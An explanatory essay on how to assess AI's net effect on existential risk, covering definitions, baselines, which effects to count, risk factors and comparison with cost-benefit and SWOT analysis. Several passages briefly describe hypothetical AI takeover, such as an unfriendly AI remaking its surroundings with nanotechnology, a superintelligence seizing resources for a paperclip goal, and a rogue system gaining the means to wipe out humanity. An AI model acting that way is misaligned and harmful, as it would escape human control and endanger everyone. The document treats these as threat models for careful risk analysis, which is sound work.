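# AI's net effect on existential risk: whether it can be assessed, and how the assessment differs from cost-benefit analysis

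## What does it mean to ask for AI's net effect on existential risk?

Advanced AI, meaning artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, could cause an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers. It could also prevent one. AI's net effect on existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any source in a world with advanced AI, minus the same probability in a stated alternative without it, so a positive result means that AI raises the risk. The economist Tyler Cowen claims that AI lowers net risk, others are sure that it raises it, and some doubt that anyone can know. They disagree partly about AI and partly because they use the same words for different things.

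### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period, such as a century. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the probability that humans die out. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" early, or could ruin most of its chances of a good future for ever. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since extinction destroys potential and Ord therefore doesn't need to list it separately.

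Existential risks include some catastrophes that humanity survives. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an example in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and everyone starves. If only extinction counted, the catastrophe would be the eruption, even though humanity had lost nearly everything worth having when the regime took hold. Bostrom's classification covers such cases. Besides extinction, it lists permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity" (roughly, the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve); flawed realization, in which humanity reaches it but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of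 the possible value; and subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong.

The definition also excludes some terrible events. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the survivors could go on to live out the rest of history. The 99% war would be a global catastrophe either way, but an existential one only if civilization never recovered. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already distinguished "endurable" disasters, which the victims recover from or find ways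 of coping with, from "terminal" ones. AI could therefore prevent a war that would have killed a billion people and still leave existential risk roughly unchanged, if humanity would have recovered from that war anyway.

Permanence is awkward to build into a forecast. Cotton-Barratt and Ord vary their story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. If nobody escapes, the takeover was an existential catastrophe; if somebody does, the loss turns out not to have been permanent, and by Bostrom's wording it seems that no catastrophe took place. They propose to look at expected value instead, that is, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of that value. Greaves gives this a more exact form. Write E(V) for the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V)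 for what it would be if some event C happened, and E_X(V) for what it would be if humanity went immediately and painlessly extinct. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

where α is a large fraction. She would accept 90% for it, or 50%. A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown passes this test easily, as it should. The cost of the formula is the letter V. Nobody can apply it without some view of what makes a future good, and people's views on that part company quickly once AI enters the story.

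### If AI replaces humanity

Suppose that AI displaces humanity until no humans remain, and the machines build a civilization that flourishes for millions of years. Has an existential catastrophe happened?

This problem came up in *Discussion Thread*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether it is better to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to improve the futures in which "we survive". A footnote defined "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. One participant pointed out that, under this definition, AI could take over, cause an existential catastrophe and kill every biological human without this counting as extinction, so long as the AI survived. He ignored the footnote and voted on the ordinary meaning. An organiser then suggested counting worlds with morally valuable digital minds as survival, and worlds that belong to AI without consciousness or moral value as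 extinction. Another participant replied that people who disagree about what is valuable would then also disagree about what counts as extinction, and asked how to classify a world in which some small component of the AI has a little moral value.

Philosophers also disagree about when replacement by AI would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom does not think the biological species is what matters, and he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. But he treats the replacement of biological minds by machines that lack consciousness as a "flawed realization", because the future might be rich and capable but have nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. In his terms, that is an existential catastrophe without extinction. Greaves argues that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience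 that made humans special. She adds in a footnote that even replacement by a non-sentient successor might not be a catastrophe if that successor created many other beings whose lives go well.

The choice of definition changes the estimate of existential risk. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI replaces humanity this century and thinks the successors would flourish in half of those cases. Her extinction risk from replacement is 10%. Her existential risk is also 10% if the death of all humans always counts, but 5% if she follows Greaves and excludes the cases where the successors flourish, even though her beliefs about the facts are the same. Excluding those cases lowers the estimate for AI but leaves most other risks unchanged, because an asteroid or an engineered virus would leave no civilization to flourish in humanity's place. The workable convention is to count the death of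 all humans as an existential catastrophe, which is how most listeners will understand the phrase, and to ask anyone who treats AI successors as survivors to say so.

### Total risk, net effect and baseline

Total existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any source, including AI. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the issue typically put this risk at 10–20% for this century, but he warned that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement. He thought most of the risk came from human activity, particularly future technology. Humanity has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred.

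AI's net effect on existential risk is the change it makes to the total risk from all sources, so AI can be dangerous and still lower the total. Similarly, an operation that kills one patient in fifty is dangerous, but it may make a patient safer if their disease kills one in five. Suppose, using invented figures, that the total risk for the century would be 15% without advanced AI. With it, AI itself brings an 8% chance of catastrophe, but it helps so much against pandemics and nuclear war that all other risks together fall to 5%. The total is then 13%, two percentage points lower, even though AI is the largest single danger. AI could also raise the total while rarely causing a catastrophe itself. If its own risk were only 1%, but it put weapons within reach of so many people that the other risks rose to 18%, the total would be 19%.

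Bostrom gives a reason to expect AI to provide at least some protection. A technologically mature civilization would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers (superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans), so it would be better at foreseeing dangers and planning against them. He adds that foresight doesn't help when no effective action is available. Humanity also has to survive until it reaches technological maturity to benefit from it.

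The net effect also depends on the baseline, the world "without AI" chosen for comparison. This choice gets less attention than it deserves. Three baselines are common: a world that never builds advanced AI, one that builds it later, and one that builds it more carefully.

The simplest baseline to state, and probably the strangest to think through, is a world that never builds advanced AI. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, and he lists creating superintelligent minds among the things a mature civilization could do. A world that never builds advanced AI may well have stagnated for good, so anyone who uses his definition with this baseline risks including a catastrophe in the world that was supposed to be the safe comparison. Counting only extinctions avoids this problem but raises another. A world might never build advanced AI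 because a nuclear war destroyed its industry first, so worlds without AI may look dangerous for reasons unrelated to the lack of AI. Greaves, in her discussion of definitions, insists on separating what an event causes from what it is merely evidence of, and the same caution applies here. The baseline therefore has to be this world with only AI removed, however artificial that is.

If the baseline is a delay of, say, twenty years, humanity would face its other dangers without AI's help during that time, but would also have longer to learn how to build AI safely. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how large those other dangers are and on what people would do with the time. If the baseline is more careful AI development, most of AI's protective benefits occur in both scenarios and cancel out. The remaining differences are the extra danger of haste and the time that extra care takes.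 So a person can consistently believe that AI as companies now build it is safer than no AI ever but more dangerous than AI built with more care. Two people who disagree about whether "AI" raises existential risk may have different baselines in mind.

### Where the two-sided question comes from

Yudkowsky (2008) made an early attempt to consider both how AI could increase global risk and how it could reduce it, in the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a draft dated August 2006, he wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite (Yudkowsky, 2006).

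On the negative side, he worries less about malice than about mistaken confidence. Few people would knowingly press a button that caused a global catastrophe, but someone might press it believing that it did something else. Researchers could build a powerful AI from working parts without deeply understanding the whole, and expect it to be friendly only because they hoped it would be. Such an AI might then design molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) and remake its surroundings to suit whatever goal it had. It could kill people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms.

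AI's potential benefits come from the same power as its potential harms. Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate both because they think of intelligence as the gap between a professor and an ordinary person, when they should think of the gap between humans and other animals. In his view, a "Friendly" AI, meaning one with reliably benevolent motives, could solve any problem that can be solved by creative thought or by moving atoms, including all disease and not only cancer.

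The chapter considers AI alongside other dangers, above all nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected offensive uses of nanotechnology to come more easily than defensive ones, as guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. To decide whether AI should come before or after nanotechnology, he asks whether each would help with the other. He thinks success with AI should help considerably in dealing with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would supply enormous computers that make AI easier to build but do nothing to make it friendly. All else being equal, he would greatly prefer Friendly AI to come first. His argument depends on the AI being friendly, so it offers no reassurance about an unfriendly AI that arrives early.

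Yudkowsky's choice of baseline also matters. He did not find it plausible that humanity would continue indefinitely without any mind ever exceeding human level, and he thought giving up a technology altogether tends to require unattainable unanimity. That leaves the order and speed of inventions to argue about. He has since argued strongly for one side. His book on superhuman AI with Nate Soares (2025) is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

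The chapter contains no net figure, partly because, as Yudkowsky explains, AI has no actuarial statistics like those that let people assign a small annual probability to an asteroid strike. A second obstacle is deciding which of AI's effects bear on existential risk. Two years later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) warned that a broad range of AI designs could cause human extinction while pursuing their goals. They also wrote that a well-designed AI could end diseases, help avert long-term nuclear risks, and make lives richer and more meaningful. Averting nuclear risks bears on whether humanity survives, but richer lives may be worth a great deal without changing the odds of survival. Whether ending diseases would change those odds depends on which diseases. Anyone who wants AI's net effect on existential risk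 therefore has to decide which effects to count and find out whether a net figure is possible.

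## Which effects of AI belong in the count, and which do not?

Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If AI cured it, few achievements in history would compare, yet the probability of an existential catastrophe would hardly move, because cancer was never going to end humanity or destroy its long-term potential. Much of what people hope and fear from AI is like this. Participants in the debate often lean on an argument for leaving such effects out, but they seldom spell it out. A reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

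1. The question is how AI changes the probability of an existential catastrophe.
2. An effect of AI bears on the answer only if it changes that probability.
3. Most of AI's benefits and harms do not change it appreciably.
4. So most of AI's benefits and harms stay out of the count, however large they are.

Premise 1 only defines the subject. Premise 2 nearly follows from it, just as a diet's taste doesn't affect weight loss unless it changes how much people eat. Premise 3 is a claim about the world, so it could be false, and nobody has checked the thousands of effects it covers one by one. Even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a thousand effects that are each too small to notice could still add up to something noticeable.

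An effect can be enormous in lives or money but tiny in existential risk. The words "however large" mean only this, though they sound callous. Whether existential risk alone should guide decisions about AI is a separate moral question that this count doesn't settle. The count excludes harms for the same reason it excludes benefits, so it leaves out biased lending decisions and illustrators' lost jobs along with safer cars.

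### General benefits and existential ones

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The computer scientist Andrew Ng replied in the letter *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He also called AI's net impact "a massive contribution to society", saying that it saves lives through better healthcare and safer cars, improves education, and makes healthy food more affordable.

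Ng's doubt about how AI could kill everyone is a direct reply to the statement. His list of benefits isn't, because AI could deliver all or none of them whether its chance of ending humanity were 5% or zero. The same goes for most of the risks he accepts, such as bias, inaccurate outputs and job displacement. Concentration of power, which he also mentions, could be an exception if it became extreme and permanent.

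Ng's *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from December 2023, comes closer to the right question. He points out that AI can help with dangers unrelated to AI, such as climate change and pandemics. He argues that anyone who studies how AI raises some catastrophic risks "must also model how it decreases other risks", as a net estimate requires. But he soon returns to cheap doctors and tutors, and groups them with help on climate change and pandemics as benefits of cheap intelligence.

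Even "pandemics" is too broad an entry, because halving the deaths from Covid-19 would have barely changed existential risk. "Climate change" is also too broad, because only its most extreme outcomes would affect that risk much.

Ng could have made his case without the doctors and tutors. In the same statement, he estimates the chance that AI takes over and wipes out humanity in the next hundred years. He allows less than 0.1% for a leading AI system going rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1% for other AI systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1% for the rogue system gaining the means. Multiplying these limits gives one in ten million. He offers this to illustrate the method and admits that some of the assumptions are debatable. But if the figure is right and takeover is the only way AI adds to existential risk, lowering the chance of an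 extinction-level pandemic by one in a million would alone reduce the risk by ten times as much as AI adds.

A later letter, *The World Needs More Intelligence* (Ng 2024), asks instead whether people are better off with more intelligence in the world or less. A person could answer "more" and still believe that AI raises existential risk, because a world can be richer and wiser in most of its possible futures and also have a greater chance of losing everything. *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, a 2023 newsletter essay, sides with Ng and argues that humanity faces greater existential risks if it does not pursue advanced AI. Its list of dangers is more suitable, and includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Whether AI would help much against any of these is open to dispute, but any effect it has on them belongs in the count.

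People can easily make the mistake of counting benefits that don't reduce existential risk, but it is also easy to correct. In an online discussion of AI risk, one writer claimed that future AI would help with many existential risks. The writer's examples were that it could detect rogue asteroids and that it could improve the economy enough to save a few million children a year from starvation. Another participant asked how much risk such benefits were worth. The writer answered that there was no need to compare starving children with extinction, because the point was that AI might lower existential risk overall, and conceded that mentioning the children had probably been a mistake. The case for saving the children was just as strong as before, and dropping the example left a claim about asteroids and other existential dangers that people could examine.

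Ord works under the same restriction. When he revisited the subject of *The Precipice* almost four years after its publication, he covered climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Much had happened in all four areas, but he discussed only what had changed about existential risk.

### Risk factors

An effect of AI can belong in the count even if it could not destroy or save humanity by itself. No one expects disinformation to kill everyone, for example, but it might make it more likely that something else does. Some people would use a stricter test and count only factors capable of destroying or saving humanity. That test works well on the easy cases. Deflecting an asteroid could save humanity and a pathogen designed with AI might destroy it, so both count, while a cancer cure does not. But the test also excludes disinformation, mass unemployment and faster economic growth.

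Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that cannot itself cause an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or weakens humanity's ability to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers. Even if the war itself left many survivors, it could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to invent something worse.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how AI could raise existential risk in this indirect way without reaching human level. One way is through rivalry between states. If governments see AI as a race, they have reason to skimp on safety, build autonomous weapons, and divert attention and money from other dangers. If the rivalry turns military, a nuclear first strike becomes more likely, and some states might also develop biological weapons. If the habit of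 skimping on safety lasts until somebody builds human-level AI, it increases the danger from that AI too.

AI can also affect existential risk by changing what people read and believe. Internet companies use AI to choose what their users see, and tune it to hold attention, which favours material that makes people angry. Political opponents then find it harder to compromise, and laws against serious dangers become harder to pass. In a pandemic, people who have learned to distrust the authorities may refuse quarantines and vaccines. Realistic fake video also makes lies more convincing and lets guilty politicians dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

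Surveillance affects existential risk more directly. AI can help a government watch its citizens so closely that resistance becomes hopeless, which could make a worldwide dictatorship permanent. At the other extreme, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not expect AI to make natural hazards such as asteroid strikes or supervolcanoes significantly more dangerous, apart from its general effects on how well societies cope.

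These plausible pathways are enough to show that the strict wording leaves out real causes, but not how large those causes are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw the pathways as a diagram, with arrows from AI's effects to the sources of existential risk, and use the number of arrows as a crude guide to each effect's importance. Tension between states acts on five of the six sources of risk they identify. AI's effect on the relation between states and citizens acts only on the risk of permanent repression, so they tentatively rank it lower. They are right to call such deductions "speculative at best", because a single arrow could stand for more risk than five others put together, and the arrow to permanent global repression might be such a case.

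The diagram also leaves out most of the protection that AI could provide. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could be a powerful tool against existential risks, but they set the benefits aside because they did not aim to assess the net effect. A net estimate must count indirect protection on the same terms as indirect danger, so if it includes fake video because it erodes trust, it must also include software that reliably exposes fake video.

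Another weakness of the strict wording is that whether a cause counts as direct or indirect depends on how closely it is described. Nearly everyone would list nuclear war among the things that could destroy humanity, but the explosions would not reach most people. The fear is that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth, harvests would fail, and the survivors would starve or civilization would break down for good. Described in that detail, nuclear war would destroy humanity indirectly, through a long chain of events.

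### Catastrophes that build up slowly

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. In the standard example, a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, seizes the world's resources to pursue it. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken the economy, politics and public trust over the years, until a shock that a stronger society would have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

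Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Propaganda tailored to each reader has made public debate almost impossible, and governments of every kind watch their citizens constantly. Billions of household devices are poorly secured, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order, governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

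The story gives good reasons to think these problems would aggravate one another, but much weaker reasons to think a terrible decade would lead to a collapse that is never reversed. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. But Covid-19 is poor evidence that the world would fail to recover from such a crisis, because the world did recover from Covid-19. The pathogens in the story should also be considered separately, since a sufficiently deadly one could kill on a vast scale even in a stable and trusting society.

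Her hypothesis differs less from Ord's view than the labels suggest. She quotes Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", but that describes the catastrophe and leaves its causes open. Ord's concept of a risk factor allows for causes that work slowly. Sudden and slow causes lead to the same outcome, so they should be counted together.

Accumulation complicates testing effects one at a time, because effects that depend on one another have to be counted as a group. Suppose, for illustration, that five disruptions bring about a collapse only if all five occur. Together they raise existential risk by two percentage points, but any four of them don't raise it at all. Adding any one disruption to a world with none makes no difference, while removing any one from a world with all five lowers the risk by the full two points. Summing the five results gives zero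 by the first method and ten points by the second, when the true figure is two.

Kasirzadeh does not think every social harm from AI has existential implications, but she leaves later work to determine how much accumulated damage is too much. Without such a limit, the accumulative hypothesis could justify counting almost anything.

### A pathway and a threshold

The looser wording, on which an effect counts if it changes the probability at all, has the same problem. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include the carbon emissions from training AI, and cite an estimate of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one language model. Those emissions warm the planet and so slightly raise the chance of the worst climate outcomes, but they are less than a hundred-millionth of the roughly 40 billion tonnes the world emits each year. Even a cancer cure changes existential risk by some minute amount, if only because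 a few of the patients it saves will be diplomats or virologists whose work affects that risk.

So the strict wording leaves out too much and the loose wording lets in nearly everything. A usable rule needs a pathway to keep out effects that are merely important, and a threshold to keep out effects that are merely connected:

An effect of AI belongs in the count if (a) someone can describe how it could lead to or help prevent an existential catastrophe, and (b) it could plausibly change total existential risk this century in that way by at least 0.1 percentage points, compared with the stated baseline. If effects matter only in combination, the test applies to the group.

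The pathway has to run all the way to extinction or permanent loss. It isn't enough for it to reach a disaster and stop there, which is where many accounts of AI's dangers do stop. For a risk factor, the size of the change is

change in risk = [P(F with AI) − P(F without AI)] × [P(X if F) − P(X if not F)]

where F is the risk factor, X is an existential catastrophe, and P means "the probability of". The formula assumes that AI affects X only by making F more or less likely. Suppose that rivalry over AI raised the chance of a great-power war this century from 20% to 25%, and that such a war made an existential catastrophe four percentage points more likely. The change in risk would be 5% of 4 points, or 0.2 points, so the rivalry would count. Someone who thinks these made-up inputs are silly can say which one and replace it, and that is most of the reason for writing them down.

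The threshold of 0.1 points is a choice that suits a debate in which Ord, for example, puts the existential risk from AI itself at one in ten for the coming century. An effect a hundredth of that size is unlikely to decide whether the total goes up or down. Someone who accepts Ng's figure of one in ten million would need a far lower threshold. Whatever the threshold, the effects below it still need a rough check, because fifty omitted effects of 0.05 points each, all in the same direction, would add up to 2.5 points. The phrase "could plausibly" is deliberately generous, so that an uncertain effect stays in the count until somebody gives a reason to think it is small.

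Applied to six effects that people often bring up, the rule gives different answers from either of the simpler wordings:

| Effect of AI | Could itself destroy or save humanity | Changes the probability at all | Has a pathway and meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cure | No | Yes | No |
| Asteroid deflection | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| AI-designed pathogens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation | No | Yes | Yes, through the risks it worsens |
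| Mass unemployment | No | Yes | Only with other causes of conflict |
| Faster economic growth | No | Yes | Yes, in both directions |

The asteroid result may surprise people, since asteroids are among the first examples they think of. But humanity's long survival puts a rough limit on the danger from nature. If natural hazards had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping humans out each century, the chance of surviving the 3,000 centuries they have would have been only about 5%. The natural risk per century is therefore probably below 0.1 percentage points. Asteroids account for only part of that risk, and AI could remove only the part that astronomers and engineers would not have dealt with anyway. Deflecting an asteroid that was about to hit would save everyone, but the ability to do so is worth very little in this sum because it is so unlikely to be needed.

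AI's effect on the risk from pathogens is the clearest case for inclusion. *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng 2023) identifies deliberate misuse of AI, especially to make a bioweapon, as the main doomsday risk that deserves more study, though Ng doubted that AI would help an attacker much. He argued that an attack takes many steps, so if AI speeds up one that accounts for 10% of the effort, at least 90% remains. This objection rightly addresses the size of the effect, but it treats the total amount of work as the obstacle. If would-be attackers usually fail at one step for lack of know-how, help with that step could matter far more than its share of the work. Ng allows for something like this when he says that AI might expose specialized procedures that were not publicly known, and he was writing about the models of 2023. Whatever the evidence on newer models, an effect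 on existential risk of one in a thousand over a century is hard to rule out.

A cancer cure does not belong in the count, even though it may come from the same advances in biology as a bioweapon. In his Senate statement, Ng suggests that if drug companies began producing many quick, cheap cures, it would be an early warning that bioweapons were becoming easier to build. The cures would be evidence of that danger but would not cause it. The knowledge that makes both cures and bioweapons possible should be counted once, under pathogens.

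Disinformation belongs in the count because it increases existing risks. If the existential risk from engineered pandemics were 3%, say, and the distrust that AI creates raised it by a tenth, the increase would be 0.3 percentage points. That increase should be counted under pandemics, with similar adjustments under nuclear war and climate change. Listing disinformation separately as well would count the same harm twice. Only the disinformation that advanced AI adds should count. Most of what Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe comes from systems that social media companies were already running in 2022. Those systems would also exist in the baseline world without advanced AI, so their effects cancel out.

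Mass unemployment could raise existential risk by contributing to war, as it has before. It helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, and the war that followed produced the atomic bomb. Still, unemployment is usually one cause of conflict among several. If it raised the chance of a great-power war by one percentage point, and such a war added four points to existential risk, as assumed earlier, the risk would rise by 0.04 points, which is too small to count alone. Grouped with an arms race and a collapse of public trust, it could easily be part of a combined effect large enough to count. Job losses on the scale of Kasirzadeh's story might be large enough on their own.

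Faster economic growth is hard to count because it could substantially lower or raise existential risk. Richer countries can afford vaccine factories, food reserves and safety research, and people whose lives are improving may be less willing to go to war. Growth also brings dangerous technologies sooner and leaves less time to prepare for each of them. Nobody has settled whether these effects nearly cancel out, so the count should include both as separate entries. It should exclude the additional income itself, which is what most people mean when they call growth a benefit.

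## How does this differ from cost-benefit analysis and SWOT analysis?

Existential-risk accounting is narrower than cost-benefit analysis or SWOT analysis because it counts an effect only by how much it changes the probability of existential catastrophe. Cost-benefit analysis, which economists usually use to judge a technology, converts all effects on people's welfare into one unit, usually money, and adds them up. SWOT analysis, which business planners often use, is a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The same facts about AI can lead to a different answer under each method. For example, an economist would put extra income near the top of a list of AI's benefits, but existential-risk accounting leaves it out.

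### How each method works

SWOT analysis takes the least work. Planners fill four boxes with the strengths and weaknesses of their own organisation or project, and the opportunities and threats that come from outside. They can include anything that somebody in the room thinks matters. The entries have no common unit and nobody adds them up, so a SWOT table for AI could list human extinction in the same box as copyright lawsuits without showing which matters more. The table helps people notice what they had overlooked, but they have to decide what to do by some other means.

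Cost-benefit analysis estimates a project's net benefit in money. The analyst chooses a baseline and decides whose welfare to count, usually that of her own country's citizens. She estimates every effect the project would have on them and converts each into money, based on what people would pay to get or avoid it. She multiplies uncertain effects by their probabilities, discounts future ones, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. The project passes if the result is positive. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* explains that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, under an order from President Clinton.

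To include deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, economists use the value of a statistical life. This is the money people would give up for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying each year in return for $1,180 more in pay, ten thousand of them together receive an extra $11.8 million, and on average one more of them dies. The value of a statistical life is then $11.8 million, which was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, within a range of roughly $7 million to $16.5 million. American agencies rely mostly on wages in dangerous jobs, while European ones tend to ask people directly what they would pay for a small cut in risk, so neither method produces a price for certain death.

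The discount rate can matter as much as the price put on a life. Suppose a motorway barrier costs $50 million today and will save six lives ten years from now. At $11.8 million each, those lives are worth $70.8 million. Discounted at 3% a year, they are worth $52.7 million, which is more than the barrier costs, but at 7% they are worth $36 million, which is less. In 2003 the US government told agencies to try both rates. A 2023 revision replaced them with a 2% rate that fell to 1.1% for effects in the distant future, according to the National Law Review's *OIRA Intends Final Revisions to Circular A-4 to Improve Regulatory Analysis*. The White House budget office withdrew the revision early in 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

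Existential-risk accounting also needs a baseline, but it counts only effects that pass the test of pathway and threshold. It measures them in percentage points of probability, so the analyst never has to put a monetary value on a life. She adds up the changes, adjusting for overlaps because humanity can die out only once, and gets a positive or negative number.

### One case under all three methods

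In an example with invented figures, an AI would save 20 million lives through better medicine. It would also add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of human extinction, and its work on vaccines would cut the chance of extinction from pandemics by 0.2 points. The world has 8 billion people, and for simplicity the AI has no other effects.

A SWOT analysis would list the lives saved as a strength, the protection against pandemics as an opportunity and the added danger as a threat. Someone else might categorize them differently, but the analysis still wouldn't determine whether to go ahead. Counting two good entries against one bad one would be a poor way to decide.

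A cost-benefit analysis converts the probabilities into expected deaths. A 0.5-point chance that 8 billion people die is 40 million expected deaths, and a 0.2-point cut saves 16 million. Counted in present lives, the balance is

20 + 16 − 40 = −4 million

and the AI fails. Pricing the lives in dollars wouldn't change the sign, as long as every life has the same price. It would let other benefits into the sum, though. At $5 million a life, the shortfall is worth $20 trillion, so an AI that also added $25 trillion to people's incomes would pass.

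An existential-risk assessment doesn't count the 20 million lives saved, because saving them doesn't change the odds of extinction. The AI adds 0.5 points of existential risk and removes 0.2, so it raises the risk by 0.3 points overall.

So far, cost-benefit analysis and existential-risk accounting both count against the AI. If it instead saved 30 million lives and everything else stayed the same, the balance in present lives would be +6 million, and the AI would pass the cost-benefit test. The existential-risk figure would still be +0.3 points, even if the AI saved a billion lives. The SWOT table would have the same three entries, with a larger number in one of them.

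The main difference is that a cost-benefit analysis allows enough of any benefit to make up for some risk of extinction. Existential-risk accounting doesn't weigh the two against each other, because it counts only the risk.

The two methods also weigh dangers differently. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, since humanity would probably recover. His estimate of existential risk from AI is one in ten, a hundred times higher. But if a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion, the expected deaths are 250 million from nuclear war and 800 million from AI, a ratio of only about three to one. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people, but it would then add little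 to a count of lives lost, and a fuller cost-benefit analysis would include only what living people lost.

### Where the two sums agree

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more to prevent extinction than governments now do, even if future generations don't matter at all.

They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's figures for AI and full-scale nuclear war with his 3% for engineered pandemics over the same hundred years. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. After adjusting for people who die of something else first, they estimate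 that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of precautions for the US government, including prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the full benefit at the end of the decade. Discounting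 at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

These assumptions about money all count against the package. With their own best guess of a 0.5-point cut, the standard price of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

The weak point is the size of the cut in risk, because nobody has measured what the package would do. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points as plausible by asking the reader to imagine a great many worlds that fit the present evidence. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Since they start from a risk of 1.85%, this means removing about a twentieth of it. On their cautious prices the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so their conclusion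 would hold if the true cut were a third smaller than they estimate, but not if it were half as large. The package as a whole could also pass the cost-benefit test while some of its parts failed it.

For pandemics, they can make their case without forecasting unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost. This argument is stronger than the one for AI, where there is no past disaster whose cost can be estimated.

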